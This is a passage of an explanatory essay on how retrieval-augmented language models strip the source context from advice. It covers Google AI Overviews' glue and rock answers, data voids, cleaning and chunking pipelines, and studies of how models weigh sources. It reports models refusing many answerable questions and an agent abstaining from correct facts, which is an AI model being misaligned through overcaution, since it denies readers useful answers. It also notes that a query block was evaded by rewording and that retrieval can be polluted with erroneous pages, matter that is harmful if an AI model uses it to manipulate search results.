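# Should Language Models Preserve and Signal the Provenance Context of Retrieved Advice?

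## What the setting of a piece of advice tells a reader

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI search, now answer many questions by finding web pages and rewriting them. The rewriting can remove every sign of who wrote a piece of advice and why. The best-known case dates from May 2024, when Google extended AI Overviews, short machine-written answers shown above the ordinary search results, to all its users in the United States. Users could not opt out at the time.

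Within about two weeks, people were sharing screenshots of strange answers. One suggested keeping cheese on a pizza by stirring an eighth of a cup of "non-toxic glue" into the sauce. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* traced this to an eleven-year-old comment on the discussion site Reddit. People who asked how many rocks to eat each day were told that geologists recommend "at least one small rock a day". According to The A.V. Club's *Google’s AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion*, that came almost word for word from a 2021 headline in The Onion, an American satirical newspaper. The same article found a 2005 Onion joke about the CIA's highlighter pens presented as fact. GeekWire reported that a made-up story from The Needling, a Seattle satire site, stayed in an overview for a few days.

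The rock joke reached Google indirectly. ResFrac, a company that sells geological software, had posted the opening of the Onion article on its own site because the photograph showed a geophysicist who advises the firm. The overview linked to that copy, *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021). The copy begins like a wire story, with a Berkeley dateline and a quotation from a Dr. Joseph Granger, and its text mentions The Onion only in a note that the company added in May 2024 to welcome its "AI visitors". The press also misreported how the article came to be on the site. The Journal (2024) wrote that ResFrac had scraped it, but the company says it posted the piece on purpose.

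In a blog post later that month, Google blamed the rocks answer on a "data void". Practically nobody had asked the question before the screenshots spread, and hardly any pages treated it seriously, so the overview "faithfully linked" to one of the only sites that addressed it. Google blamed the glue answer on "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums", while adding that forums are often a great source of first-hand information. The company also said that many of the screenshots were fake, including those about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant. It reported finding a breach of its content policies on fewer than one in every seven million unique queries with an overview, but that figure covers harmful, obscene and similar material, not how often the overviews presented a joke as advice.

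The term "data void" comes from research on search engines. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies it to searches for which relevant material is scarce, missing or "deeply problematic". A search engine ranks whatever it has, so poor pages rise to the top when there are few good ones. For example, results for Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people, consisted mostly of pages that weather and property sites generate automatically for every town in the country. Anyone with a new page and a little search engine optimisation could have reached the top of those results. Much of the paper is about people who exploit data voids on purpose, such as those who rushed to tie the 2017 Sutherland Springs church shooting to the left-wing Antifa movement before serious reporting existed. The Onion's writers filled the void about eating rocks by accident, and their joke did little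 harm as long as readers could see that it came from The Onion.

Google's changes, more than a dozen by its own count, mainly affected what could enter an overview and when one would appear. The company improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited satire and humour, limited user-generated content in answers that could mislead, and restricted overviews for queries where they had not proved helpful, with further refinements for health. None of the changes it described concerned the wording of an answer or what the reader learns about the source. Filtering makes sense for satire such as The Onion, since few people want dietary advice from it. It is less suitable for forums, because a filter that blocks the glue advice can also block the first-hand information that Google praises. Golebiewski and boyd had doubted for a different reason that removal would solve the problem, since a data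 void remains until good material fills it. By June, according to Roytburg (2024), in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back*, news coverage of the glue answer had itself appeared as a source for the glue advice.

### How a page becomes part of an answer

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers that encode nothing useful. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of text, much of it scraped from the web. The model repeatedly guesses the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the token that really came next a little more probable. *Context Collapse* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the result with the word "bread", whose context within the model is a statistical relationship to every other word that appears with it in the training text. Developers then usually train the model further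 on sample conversations and ratings of its answers, which gives it the even, helpful tone of an assistant. A joke about glue and a real recipe go through the same procedure. Most of the text has no label of origin, and after training there is no simple way to trace a sentence of output back to its source page.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a database or web index for documents that match a question and places them in the language model's input alongside it. The model then writes its answer from the combined text. RAG appeals to companies because it lets a model use material such as internal HR policies, which, as Moss and colleagues point out, it could never have learned from the open web. Google describes AI Overviews similarly, as a customised language model that works with its web ranking systems and shows only information that top results support.

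ResFrac called the rocks answer a case study in the training of large language models, but if Google's account is right, the model was restating a page that search had retrieved, not drawing on its training. Google says that overviews generally do not "hallucinate", or invent claims, and the rocks answer is consistent with this, since the claim had a source. The page also contained evidence that it was a joke. Further down, the same short text recommends five-pound cobblestones and reports that overzealous Americans had gone to hospital after trying to eat boulders. A model that answers from training alone has no such page to consult, but a model with retrieval can use these clues as it writes, provided that the system passes them on.

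### Provenance, setting and framing

Provenance is where a piece of text came from and who passed it on. The rock advice went from The Onion to ResFrac, then to Google's index and the overview. The provenance context, or setting for short, is who wrote the advice, for whom, for what purpose and under what assumed conditions. Comedy writers wrote the rock advice for readers who wanted to laugh, and assumed that nobody would act on it. A reader who knows only that the advice was a joke has most of the information that matters, and a stranger could not learn that it was a joke from a complete list of the sites that carried it.

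Source attribution means naming or linking the source of a claim, with or without saying what kind of source it is. Endorsement is the degree to which an answer presents a claim as something the reader can act on. "Add 1/8 cup of glue" carries full endorsement, "some cooks add glue" carries less, and "a Reddit user once joked about adding glue" carries none. Layout also affects endorsement. One Foot Tsunami's blog post *Warning* (2024) observed that Google's ordinary results had surfaced the same rock joke, but the source stood out more clearly there, so Google itself did not seem "quite so confidently wrong".

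Calibrated framing is wording that endorses advice as strongly as the advice is sound for this reader, given its source. The source's prestige is only a rough guide to soundness. A careful hobbyist's tip may deserve a firm recommendation, while a line from a hospital manual may need guarded wording if the reader is at home without a nurse. Researchers can try to measure how well the wording matches the soundness of the advice, but the idea does not depend on measurement.

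An assistant preserves the setting of a piece of advice by keeping track of it while composing the answer, and signals the setting by telling the reader about it. An assistant that treats the ResFrac page as satire and answers that people should not eat rocks has preserved the setting without signalling it, and most readers would want no more. Appending "sources may vary in quality" to every reply does not signal the setting, because the same words appear under a joke and under a clinical guideline and tell the reader nothing about either.

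A link alone meets neither aim. The rocks overview had an accurate link, but software can attach an address to a sentence without the address affecting the wording. The rocks answer reads as if that happened, because its wording would have suited a page from a national geological survey. The link pointed to a maker of geological software, which if anything made advice about rocks look better founded. Anyone who clicked on it reached what looked like a news report and had to follow a second link to reach The Onion. Google presents links as a strength of overviews because people can use them to explore further. Suspicious readers can also use them to check the advice, but links do much less for readers who have no reason to be suspicious.

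### Context collapse

Sociologists described a related loss long before language models existed. People speak differently to different audiences and rely on keeping those audiences apart, which the sociologist Erving Goffman called audience segregation in *The Presentation of Self* (1950s). He quotes the philosopher William James on the youth who is demure in front of parents and teachers but swears and swaggers "like a pirate" among his friends.

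Broadcasting made it harder to keep audiences separate. Joshua Meyrowitz argued in *No Sense of Place* (1985) that electronic media had removed the barriers between social situations. Marwick and boyd (2010), in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, retell his example of Stokely Carmichael, the Black Power advocate, who used one style of speech with black audiences and another with white ones. On television Carmichael had to choose one, and he kept the style that engaged his black audience, which alienated white viewers.

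The name for this, "context collapse", came later and from more than one person. In a recollection on downes.ca, danah boyd says that she wrote of "collapsed contexts" in a 2002 thesis that drew on Goffman and Meyrowitz, and that "context collapse" first entered her published work in the Twitter paper she wrote with Alice Marwick. The anthropologist Michael Wesch had meanwhile used the same phrase, and apparently neither built on the other's work. In *YouTube and You*, Wesch (2009) studied video diarists and described how beginners freeze in front of the webcam because anybody might be watching, now or years later. Marwick and boyd gathered 226 replies from 181 Twitter users about whom they imagined reading their posts. Some respondents censored themselves for fear that a parent or an employer would read what they wrote. Marwick and boyd also note that users often alter messages when they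 repost them, and that a reposted message may lose any reference to the original.

In its general sense, context collapse happens when text meant for one audience reaches another that lacks what it needs to read the text correctly. It also happens offline. The Society Pages' *Context Collapse* (2013), a literature review, gives weddings and funerals as old examples of social circles mixing. According to the review, online networks make content persistent, easy to copy, able to reach very large audiences and findable by search. The glue comment depended particularly on persistence and search, since it had been on Reddit for eleven years before a question about cheese brought it up again.

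The social media studies concern people who speak and then worry about who is listening, such as the student whose boss comes across the party photograph. When a language model moves the text, the risk shifts from the writer to the reader. In May 2024, the person making the pizza had more to fear than the Reddit commenter.

The reader of an overview also has less to go on. Someone who sees the glue comment on Reddit can see that it comes from a user called "Fucksmith", on a site where people often joke. Even a reposted tweet normally shows who wrote it. A model restates the advice in its usual tone, and those cues disappear unless the system deliberately keeps them. Wesch insisted that his video diarists faced too many contexts at once, not a lack of context, but the reader of an overview does lack context. A commenter can write "I was joking" under a repost, but will probably never learn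 that an overview has used the comment, and so is unlikely to correct the misreading.

Some AI researchers use the term for a different problem. Moss and colleagues, who interviewed 15 professionals about the AI tools they use at work, apply it to the way users' working contexts tend to merge as developers collect more data about them. That problem concerns the reader's situation, while the glue and rocks errors came from misjudging the writer's. Calibrated framing requires some understanding of both, because the same advice can suit one reader and harm another.

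### Satire, fiction, forums and professional settings

How much a reader loses when advice is separated from its setting depends on the setting. Satirists do not mean their advice literally. In an Onion article, a geologist recommends "hiding loose rocks inside different foods, like peanut butter or ice cream", which mocks the solemn style of dietary news. Without the newspaper's name, the sentence reads like an ordinary instruction, such as a tip for getting a dog to swallow a pill.

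Advice in fiction only has to work within the story. In a novel, a village healer might tell a soldier, "Chew the willow leaves and the fever will be gone by morning." The novelist decides whether the remedy works in the book and does not vouch for it outside the book. But the novelist, unlike the satirist, is not presenting the advice as absurd, and may even have looked it up, since willow does contain a chemical relative of aspirin. Advice from a story can therefore be right, wrong or half right, and a reader cannot tell which from the plot.

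Forum advice relies on local knowledge that its readers share. An aquarium keeper in a town with unchlorinated water tells others there, "Top the tank up straight from the tap, it's fine here." Everyone in the thread knows about the water, so nobody mentions it. Following the same advice in a city that chlorinates its water can kill the fish.

Advice written for professionals assumes skill, equipment or supervision. A hospital protocol for pain relief may read, "Repeat the dose every five minutes until the patient is comfortable." This instruction is meant for a trained nurse with a monitor that shows the patient's breathing and a doctor within call. The sentence doesn't need to mention these conditions, because nobody on the ward would follow it without them.

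These settings overlap. The glue comment was both a joke and a forum post, so either of Google's two limits, on satire and on user-generated content, might have caught it. The settings also call for different repairs. A check on truth alone would catch the advice about rocks, and perhaps the willow leaves. It could easily miss the advice about tap water and the repeated dose, because both sentences are correct in the setting they were written for. Outside that setting they lack a condition, which an answer can restore in a few words, such as "if your tap water has no chlorine", without mentioning the forum.

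## How retrieval separates advice from its setting

An assistant can add "if your tap water has no chlorine" only if its input reveals that condition. Before a web page reaches the model, software copies it, removes parts of it, splits the rest into passages, indexes them and ranks them against the question. These steps are designed to find text on the right topic efficiently, but each can discard signs of who wrote the text and why, and later steps rarely recover them.

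### Crawling and republication

A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, usually with each page's address and the time of the visit. Provenance is most complete at this stage, but the address identifies only the site that hosted the text, and another site may have published it first. The saved copy may also predate a correction.

Both problems arose when Ben Black, who runs a community news site in the Welsh new town of Cwmbran, invented a Guinness World Record for the town as an April Fools' joke. In Cwmbran Life's *Four roundabouts in Cwmbran* (2020), a resident calculates that Cwmbran has 2.75 roundabouts per square kilometre, compared with 1.46 in Milton Keynes. Black marked the story as a prank that afternoon, and the page now opens with a note about April Fools' Day. According to the BBC's *'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'*, he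 discovered the next day that a larger national news site had taken the story without permission. He tried to get that copy removed, but it stayed online. On 1 April 2025 he looked up his old stories and found an AI Overview that said Cwmbran "reportedly" had the world's highest concentration of roundabouts, above an article from a learner-driver website that made the same claim. Black described this as Google using his article, though the overview may have drawn on a copy he couldn't correct.

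At least one news agency also reported the record as fact. The American agency UPI published *Welsh town captured Guinness record for traffic roundabouts* (Hooper, 2020) on the day of the joke. The article credits Cwmbran Life for the resident's quotation but omits the resident's comic song lyrics, which were the best hint in the original. The rest is plausible, and the arithmetic works. A careful reader could recognise the Onion's rocks article as a joke from its text alone, but the only clues in UPI's version are the date and the section heading, "Odd News".

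### Cleaning

Cleaning a raw web page tends to remove dates and section headings along with menus, adverts, cookie notices and HTML, the code that gives a page its structure. Keeping everything does not work well. *PIXELRAG* (2026), which compares ways to feed web pages to models, tested a system that kept the raw HTML. That system found relevant passages about as well as one that used plain text, but its answers were worse on nearly every benchmark because the tags overwhelmed the model.

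Developers therefore use extractors, which keep a page's main content and drop the rest as "boilerplate". *Dripper* (2025) describes one that uses a small language model. Its prompt specifies a "ruthless noise filter" that rejects menus, sidebars, footers and breadcrumbs (the line, such as "Home > Humour > Food", that shows the page's section). The model must also reject uncertain cases.

Other extractors remove repeated text. The system in *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) deletes blocks of text that appear on more than half of an institution's pages. This is a sensible way to get rid of a university's cookie banner, but the same rule would delete a satire site's footer saying that all its stories are invented, because the footer appears on every page.

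*Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs* (Akbiyik, Almeida et al., 2025) describes a cleaner that the advertising company TripleLift runs on millions of documents a day. It compares each segment of a page with the page's title and description, then deletes segments that resemble known kinds of unwanted text, such as legal disclaimers, or that differ too much from the main theme. The published examples include a photo credit, a time stamp and a notice that a post about sugar might contain affiliate links. The affiliate notice is part of the setting because it reveals that the author may earn money from what readers buy. Black's note could fail both of the cleaner's tests, because it resembles a disclaimer and has little to do with roundabouts.

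Forums do somewhat better under the grading instructions in *ReScraper* (2026), another paper on extraction. These instructions count user comments on discussion pages as main content but still treat footers as boilerplate. An extractor that followed them would keep the glue comment but drop any footer notice that posts are only members' opinions.

### Splitting pages into passages

Most systems then cut the cleaned text into passages, or chunks, and store each one as a separate record. Anthropic's 2024 engineering post *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* puts the usual length at no more than a few hundred tokens. One example in the post is the chunk "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter." A reader can't tell from this chunk alone which company or quarter it refers to.

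Advice loses its conditions in the same way. On the aquarium forum, the first post in a thread may mention that the town's water is unchlorinated, while the reply about topping up the tank comes twenty posts later and lands in another chunk. A disclaimer at the foot of a long article, if it survives cleaning, ends up far from the advice it qualifies. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) lists authorship, date and section hierarchy among the information that chunking typically loses.

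Hua, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Tessera*, measured losses of this kind across the English Wikipedia. They had a model quote the fragments of a source page that supported the answer to each question, then searched for those fragments at every stage of a retrieval system. For 5,883 questions with a supporting page, the quoted evidence reached the answering model only 59.5% of the time. Some of the missing evidence never reached the index, and some was indexed but ranked too low. Later chunks of a page lacked its title, and 31% of the quoted table cells that appeared word for word in a chunk had lost the table's main column headers. In a hospital protocol, the missing header might be "with continuous monitoring".

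### Indexing by similarity

An embedding model turns the question and each chunk into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The system looks for the chunks with the highest similarity, sim(q,d), where q is the question and d is the chunk. This is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which approaches 1 as their directions converge. Many systems add BM25, an older method that scores shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. Neither method measures whether the writer was serious, so a joke phrased as a direct answer can score higher than a cautious guideline.

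Documents that share most of their wording are especially easy to confuse. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) tested a standard system on 362 non-disclosure agreements. More than 95% of the chunks it retrieved came from the wrong document. An answer based on those chunks could quote a real clause from someone else's contract and link to it accurately. Hospital protocols for adults and children may carry a similar risk, since they share much of their text.

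Similarity also does not reliably distinguish an article that recommends something from one that reports it as a mistake. After the glue answer became famous, Google stopped showing overviews for the queries that had produced it. The developer Colin McMillen then tried "how much glue to add to pizza". 9to5Google reported that the overview recommended glue again, this time based on news articles about the original error. The Verge got the same result, along with a featured snippet (Google's older format for quoting a page above the search results) that used the same information. Roytburg identified the cited article as a Business Insider piece about the incident.

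A news report that repeats the figure of an eighth of a cup closely matches a question about how much glue to use. The journalist may call the advice absurd in the headline or another paragraph, so chunking could have separated the figure from the criticism. The model may equally have had the whole article and misread it. In either case, the press coverage increased the number of pages containing the advice. Good material that quotes a mistake helps fill a data void only if the system keeps the quotation with the correction.

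### Ranking by source

After the first search, many systems use a slower model, called a reranker, to put the best candidates in order. Developers can bring in provenance at this point by weighting each passage according to its source:

score(q,d) = sim(q,d) × λ(s)

Here s is the type of source and λ(s) is the developers' rating of that type's reliability, from 0 to 1. Suppose they give forum posts 0.5 and official guidelines 0.9. A forum post with a similarity of 0.90 then scores 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45, while a guideline with a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63. The guideline ranks first even though the forum post matches the question more closely.

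In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) tested this formula on 120 health documents and ten questions. They set the weights by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research and 0.90 for government pages down to 0.40 for user-generated content and 0.30 for AI-generated text. Precision@5, the share of relevant documents among the top five, rose from 0.48 to 0.72. Relevance depended on topic, not source, so the weights can only have helped because the relevant documents tended to come from highly rated sources, which might not be true of another collection.

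The test also included ten documents with false medical claims, all labelled as user-generated or AI-generated. Their average share of the top five fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and it rose for two of the ten questions. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon did not test for significance and call the results exploratory. They also point out that anyone who can give a misleading document a respectable label escapes the penalty.

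Republication can give a text a respectable label even when nobody intends to deceive. The overview about rocks linked to ResFrac's copy, and a table of source types might well class ResFrac as an organisation, which gets 0.70 in this test. The Cwmbran case is worse, because UPI is established news, at 0.75, while Black's one-man community site might count as a blog, at 0.50. If both pages had a similarity of 0.80, UPI's uncorrected version would score 0.60 and Black's corrected original 0.40.

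Even correct labels fail in a data void. Suppose the system correctly labels the rocks article as satire and gives satire a weight of 0.2. With a similarity of 0.85, the article scores only 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17. If no other page addresses the question, the article still ranks first, because the formula only changes the order of the candidates.

A minimum score solves this part of the problem. With a cut-off of 0.40, the system would discard the joke and keep both the forum post and the guideline from the earlier example. If nothing passes, the assistant can decline to answer or rely on what the model learned in training, which is enough to advise against eating rocks. However, the cut-off would also discard an experienced keeper's post about a rare fish, which scores 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 but may be the only good source. A single cut-off treats a relevant post from a low-rated source much like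 an irrelevant page from a high-rated one. Separate minimums for similarity and source type would at least let developers decide which of the two to exclude.

Models can easily abstain too often. Banerjee and colleagues asked five leading models questions about scientific papers and found that they refused 24–40% of the answerable questions when given only a few retrieved paragraphs, compared with 13–18% when given the full papers. Refusals counted as correct on questions that had no answer, which inflated the overall scores. The sample had only 38 answerable questions, but three other models showed the same pattern on 150.

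Google seems to have chosen not to answer queries about glue. Reporters from 9to5Google and Fortune who tried such queries after the second round of errors got no overview. But Google had already blocked the original queries, and McMillen got past that block by rewording the question.

### Rewritten copies

A model can weight advice by its source only if it can recognise the source, and AI-written pages make that harder. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated the spread of such pages in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, using 1,000 questions and ten pages from Google's results for each. They had a small language model merge random selections of these pages into new articles designed to rank well, then added the articles one at a time until each question had twenty. By then, AI-written articles made up 67% of the pool but about 80% of the top ten results, both with BM25 and with a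 language model as the ranker. Answer accuracy barely moved from its initial level of about 68%, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the change in sources.

Yu and colleagues call this retrieval collapse. In their account, AI-written pages first displace other sources, and then low-quality or malicious pages enter the results. They simulated the second stage with articles that contained deliberate errors. When these articles made up at least half of the pool, they filled 19–24% of the top ten places under BM25, but almost none when a language model ranked the results.

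Accuracy probably held up in the first experiment because the merged articles were correct 67% of the time, against 52% for the originals. When several pages cover a question, a merged article can follow the majority. In a data void, the only page to rewrite may be a joke. Yu and colleagues did not test jokes, but their method shows how a rewrite would remove the signs of one. The new article has its own address and date, and it is written in the model's even tone. It leaves out the satirical newspaper's name, the commenter's username and the thread unless the model mentions them. A source table would have to class the result as a blog or an unknown site. Three rewrites of one joke could also pass for three independent sources.

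Yu and colleagues suggest that search systems should check pages before indexing them and flag fluent text that gives few sources for its claims. This might catch some rewrites, but it could also flag the many honest forum posts that cite no sources.

### Putting the setting back

In the last step, the system pastes the highest-ranked chunks into the model's prompt. Developers decide whether to include each chunk's site name, title and date. The system may store all three and use them to print a link under the answer, while the model receives only the bare text. Banerjee and colleagues compared bare paragraphs with a format that restored each paper's title and abstract and marked the gaps between paragraphs. With the restored format, four of the five leading models did better on answerable questions and one did worse.

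Restoring context earlier also improves the search. In Anthropic's method, contextual retrieval, a language model reads the whole document and writes a short introduction for each chunk. The introduction to the chunk about revenue identifies its source as ACME Corp's filing for the second quarter of 2023. In Anthropic's tests, the share of relevant documents missing from the top twenty chunks fell from 5.7% to 3.7% when the embeddings included the introductions. It fell to 2.9% when the BM25 index also included them, and to 1.9% when a reranker was added. Anthropic estimated the cost at about one dollar per million document tokens.

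Simpler additions can work too. Reuter and colleagues put a summary of about 150 characters in front of every chunk of a legal document, which greatly reduced retrieval from the wrong document. Anthropic had seen very limited gains from generic summaries, perhaps because its collections contained fewer near-identical texts. When Banerjee and colleagues added only the paper's title to each paragraph in the index, the share of questions with all their evidence in the top ten results rose from 43.5% to 61.0%. Hua and colleagues went back to the original web pages when a question was asked and selected small pieces, each with its page title, section and table headers, which improved answers by 5 to 6 percentage points. Adding the same titles and headers to the existing chunks improved answers by at most 2.2 points, so much of the gain probably came from selecting better pieces.

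Later steps can use the context only if it is in readable text. *ConTra* (Hou and Chen, 2026) showed this on a benchmark from *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) that tests whether retrievers can use the context of the whole document. Adding introductions that both the search step and the reranker could read raised ranking quality from 0.65 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. A rival system that stored the context inside the vectors was better at finding relevant passages in the first search, but its final ranking reached only 0.73 because the reranker saw the chunks without their context. Giving the reranker readable introductions to the same passages raised the figure to 0.81. An answering model that receives only the original text also lacks this context.

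For the aquarium tip, a useful introduction would be "Reply on a fishkeeping forum; the town's water is unchlorinated." None of these methods guarantees an introduction like that. Anthropic prompts its model for context that will improve search, and Hou and Chen train theirs to write introductions that raise a passage's ranking, with a check on accuracy and a penalty for length. Companies, dates and names help a search find a passage, but "this is a joke" may not. The experiments measured whether systems found the right passages and answered correctly, not whether the added context would make an answer endorse a joke less strongly. Any such effect would also depend on how models treat source labels.

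Publishers could label satire themselves. Schema.org is a shared vocabulary that website owners can add to a page's code for search engines to read. A copy of its records on MetaCPAN, an archive of Perl software, includes a pending type called SatiricalArticle, for articles that are mainly satirical and "unlikely to be literally true". Someone had suggested the idea in 2012 on a mailing list of the W3C, the main standards body for the web, but doubted that publishers such as The Onion would support it, since a label would probably slow the spread of their stories. There appears to be no published test of whether the label changes AI answers. It could do so only if the system read it before cleaning strips out the code, then stored it with every chunk.

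A label in the code of The Onion's page would appear on ResFrac's site only if ResFrac had copied it along with the text. In its labels for reviews of images and videos, Schema.org defines *SatireOrParodyContent* as material that its publisher presents as humour or political commentary. Under that definition, a copy shared without that context is more likely to be rated "missing context". A similar rule for articles would let reviewers distinguish The Onion's original from ResFrac's copy, but they would have to find the copy first.

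## How models weigh the sources they are shown

Even if a source label is kept through every step and the model reads "Source: theonion.com" directly above the advice about rocks, the label helps only if it changes the answer. Researchers usually test whether it does by using documents about invented people, places and organisations, so that the model can't rely on what it learned in training.

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) took this approach in *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), citing the glue and rocks answers as examples of the problem. They had GPT-4o write about fictional government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in seven styles: Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, fanfiction.net, and rambling documents with no stated author. In one example, a text in Britannica's style gives an institute's annual budget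 as $11 billion, while a worried mother in the matching fan fiction recalls reading that it was $9.5 billion.

Every document came with a web address and appeared among unrelated web pages to imitate search results. The prompt told the model to judge the quality of its sources and "discard those that are less trustworthy".

### Ignoring, choosing and filtering

Ahdritz and Kleiman set three tasks. In "ignoring dubious sources", the only document that answers the question is unreliable, and the model should reply "I don't know". In "resolving contradictions", a reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures, and the model should report the reliable one. In "active filtering", the two documents contain different facts about the same subject, and the model should write a summary that omits the unreliable document's fact. The table shows how often four models failed.

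| Documents available | GPT-4o | o3 | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question: fan fiction only | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.7% | 71.3% |
| Question: fan fiction contradicts Britannica | 24.3% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Question: Reddit contradicts Britannica | 27.7% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 8.0% |
| Summary: fan fiction and Britannica | 29.5% | 48.7% | 33.5% | 6.7% |
| Summary: Reddit and Britannica | 60.2% | 60.8% | 68.2% | 57.3% |

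All four models date from April 2025 or earlier. o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning did not help o3 when fan fiction was the only source, since it repeated the story's figure as often as GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. Gemini did best on this task, which resembles a data void, but it still failed 46.7% of the time with unattributed documents and 37.3% with 4chan.

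The reasoning models did far better when Britannica contradicted the story, so they could evidently tell the two sources apart. But the problem returned when they wrote summaries. o3 almost always chose Britannica's figure over Reddit's, yet 60.8% of its summaries included the fact that came only from Reddit. A model has to choose between sources when they contradict each other, but it can include compatible facts from both in a summary. The glue advice also had little to contradict it, since recipe writers have no reason to mention that pizza sauce contains no glue.

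Some of these failures are debatable. The instruction to discard "less trustworthy" sources implies a comparison, and when fan fiction was the only source, there was nothing relevant to compare it with. Ahdritz and Kleiman class forums like Reddit as potentially trustworthy, so a summary that uses a Reddit fact isn't clearly wrong. They also ran the contradiction task on real news articles, pairing Reuters with unreliable sites and inserting trivial disagreements, such as the colour of Colin Powell's shirt. Gemini failed on 24% of these pairs, but it answered "I don't know" on 22%, so it rarely repeated the unreliable site's version.

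A more serious limit for advice is that the scoring accepts only silence or a choice of one source. A helpful answer to the budget question might be "A fan-fiction story puts it at $9.5 billion, but I found no factual source." The prompt's instruction to give "nothing but the answer" rules this out. In the contradiction task, an answer that reports both figures counts as wrong. In the summary task, the grader looks for the unreliable source's fact, so putting "one Reddit user says" in front of it would probably not help. The aquarium keeper's tip about tap water belongs in an answer along with its condition, but a model that included both could still fail a test of this kind.

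### Which sources models favour

The SMeL documents differ in style as well as in address, and either could have influenced the models. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) isolated the source label by presenting the facts in plain tables. They tested 13 open-weight (downloadable) models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families of 2024 and 2025. Each of their 7,440 conflict pairs consists of two tables about the same invented person, building or other entity. The tables differ in one value, such as a date of birth, and the model has to choose between the two values. The sources are also invented and are government agencies, newspapers, private individuals, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505.

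They defined source preference (SP) as a change in probability:

SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

P(A | C) is the probability the model gives answer A when the tables have no sources, scaled so that the probabilities of A and B add up to 1. P(A | C′) is the probability once each table has a source. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.52 without sources, and 0.70 when A comes from a civil registry and B from a social media user. The source preference is 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points in favour of the registry. The subtraction removes any tendency to pick A regardless of its source. An answer's position also affects its probability, so Schuster and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

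Eleven of the 13 models preferred government and newspaper sources to private people and social media users. The combined ranking put government first, then newspapers, then private people and social media users together. All 13 favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

The two values in each pair were equally plausible, so these results show which source labels the models prefer, but not whether that preference improves their answers. Preferring a civil registry to a stranger is a sensible default for dates of birth, but a poor one for advice that depends on local experience. Follower counts can mislead, since a joke account can easily have more followers than a town's water company. The models also seldom declined to choose. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't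 be answered", nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 13%, even when the sources were shown.

Tests with real websites found much weaker effects. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a particular news site gave a certain figure and asked for its answer again. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in reliability, as measured by a composite of published ratings. When two sites differed in reliability, the models moved further towards the more reliable one only 51–52% of the time, barely above chance. The size of the change correlated very weakly with a site's popularity (0.07) and even more weakly with its reliability (0.03). Newer and larger models were better at resisting false figures but no better at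 distinguishing between sites.

The design probably contributed to the low scores. Four of the five versions of each figure were wrong by a factor of two or three, so a model with a rough estimate of the answer could reasonably ignore them, whoever published them. The name of an obscure news site also provides less information than the words "civil registry". Still, a system that gives the model only a site's name seems to rely on information about the site that the model uses weakly, if it has learned it at all.

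Some newer models become more cautious when a source looks bad. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested search agents, models that can search repeatedly before they answer, by replacing their search results with synthetic pages that contained correct facts but seemed to come from known fake or misleading sites. Search-R1, a small open agent, answered correctly 78–80% of the time whether or not the pages looked trustworthy. GPT-5-mini abstained more often at low reasoning effort (22.5% of runs, up from 14.0%). At high effort it kept searching, and the share of runs that hit the limit of 100 searches without an answer rose from 32.0% to 62.7%. Since the facts were correct, readers lost useful information that the model could have given along with a description of the site.

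### Repetition

A web search often returns several copies of one claim. Schuster and colleagues tested how repetition affects models by setting a government source against social media users, the highest- and lowest-ranked kinds of source. When two users' identical tables appeared separately, the models' preference shifted toward the users by an average of 33.9 points, and all the models favored the users. When one table named both users, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models still favored the government. When one user's table appeared twice, the shift was 30.0 points. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text, and hardly at all to the number of people supporting it.

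A prompt warning that repetition should not influence the choice reduced the effect, but usually too little to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then fine-tuned the smallest Gemma 3 model in their set, using an unchanged copy of it as a teacher. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further. The adjusted model, or student, learned by minimising this quantity:

L = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

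D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give A and B the same probabilities. The first term keeps the student close to its original preferences, and the second trains it to answer as if the repeated table had appeared only once.

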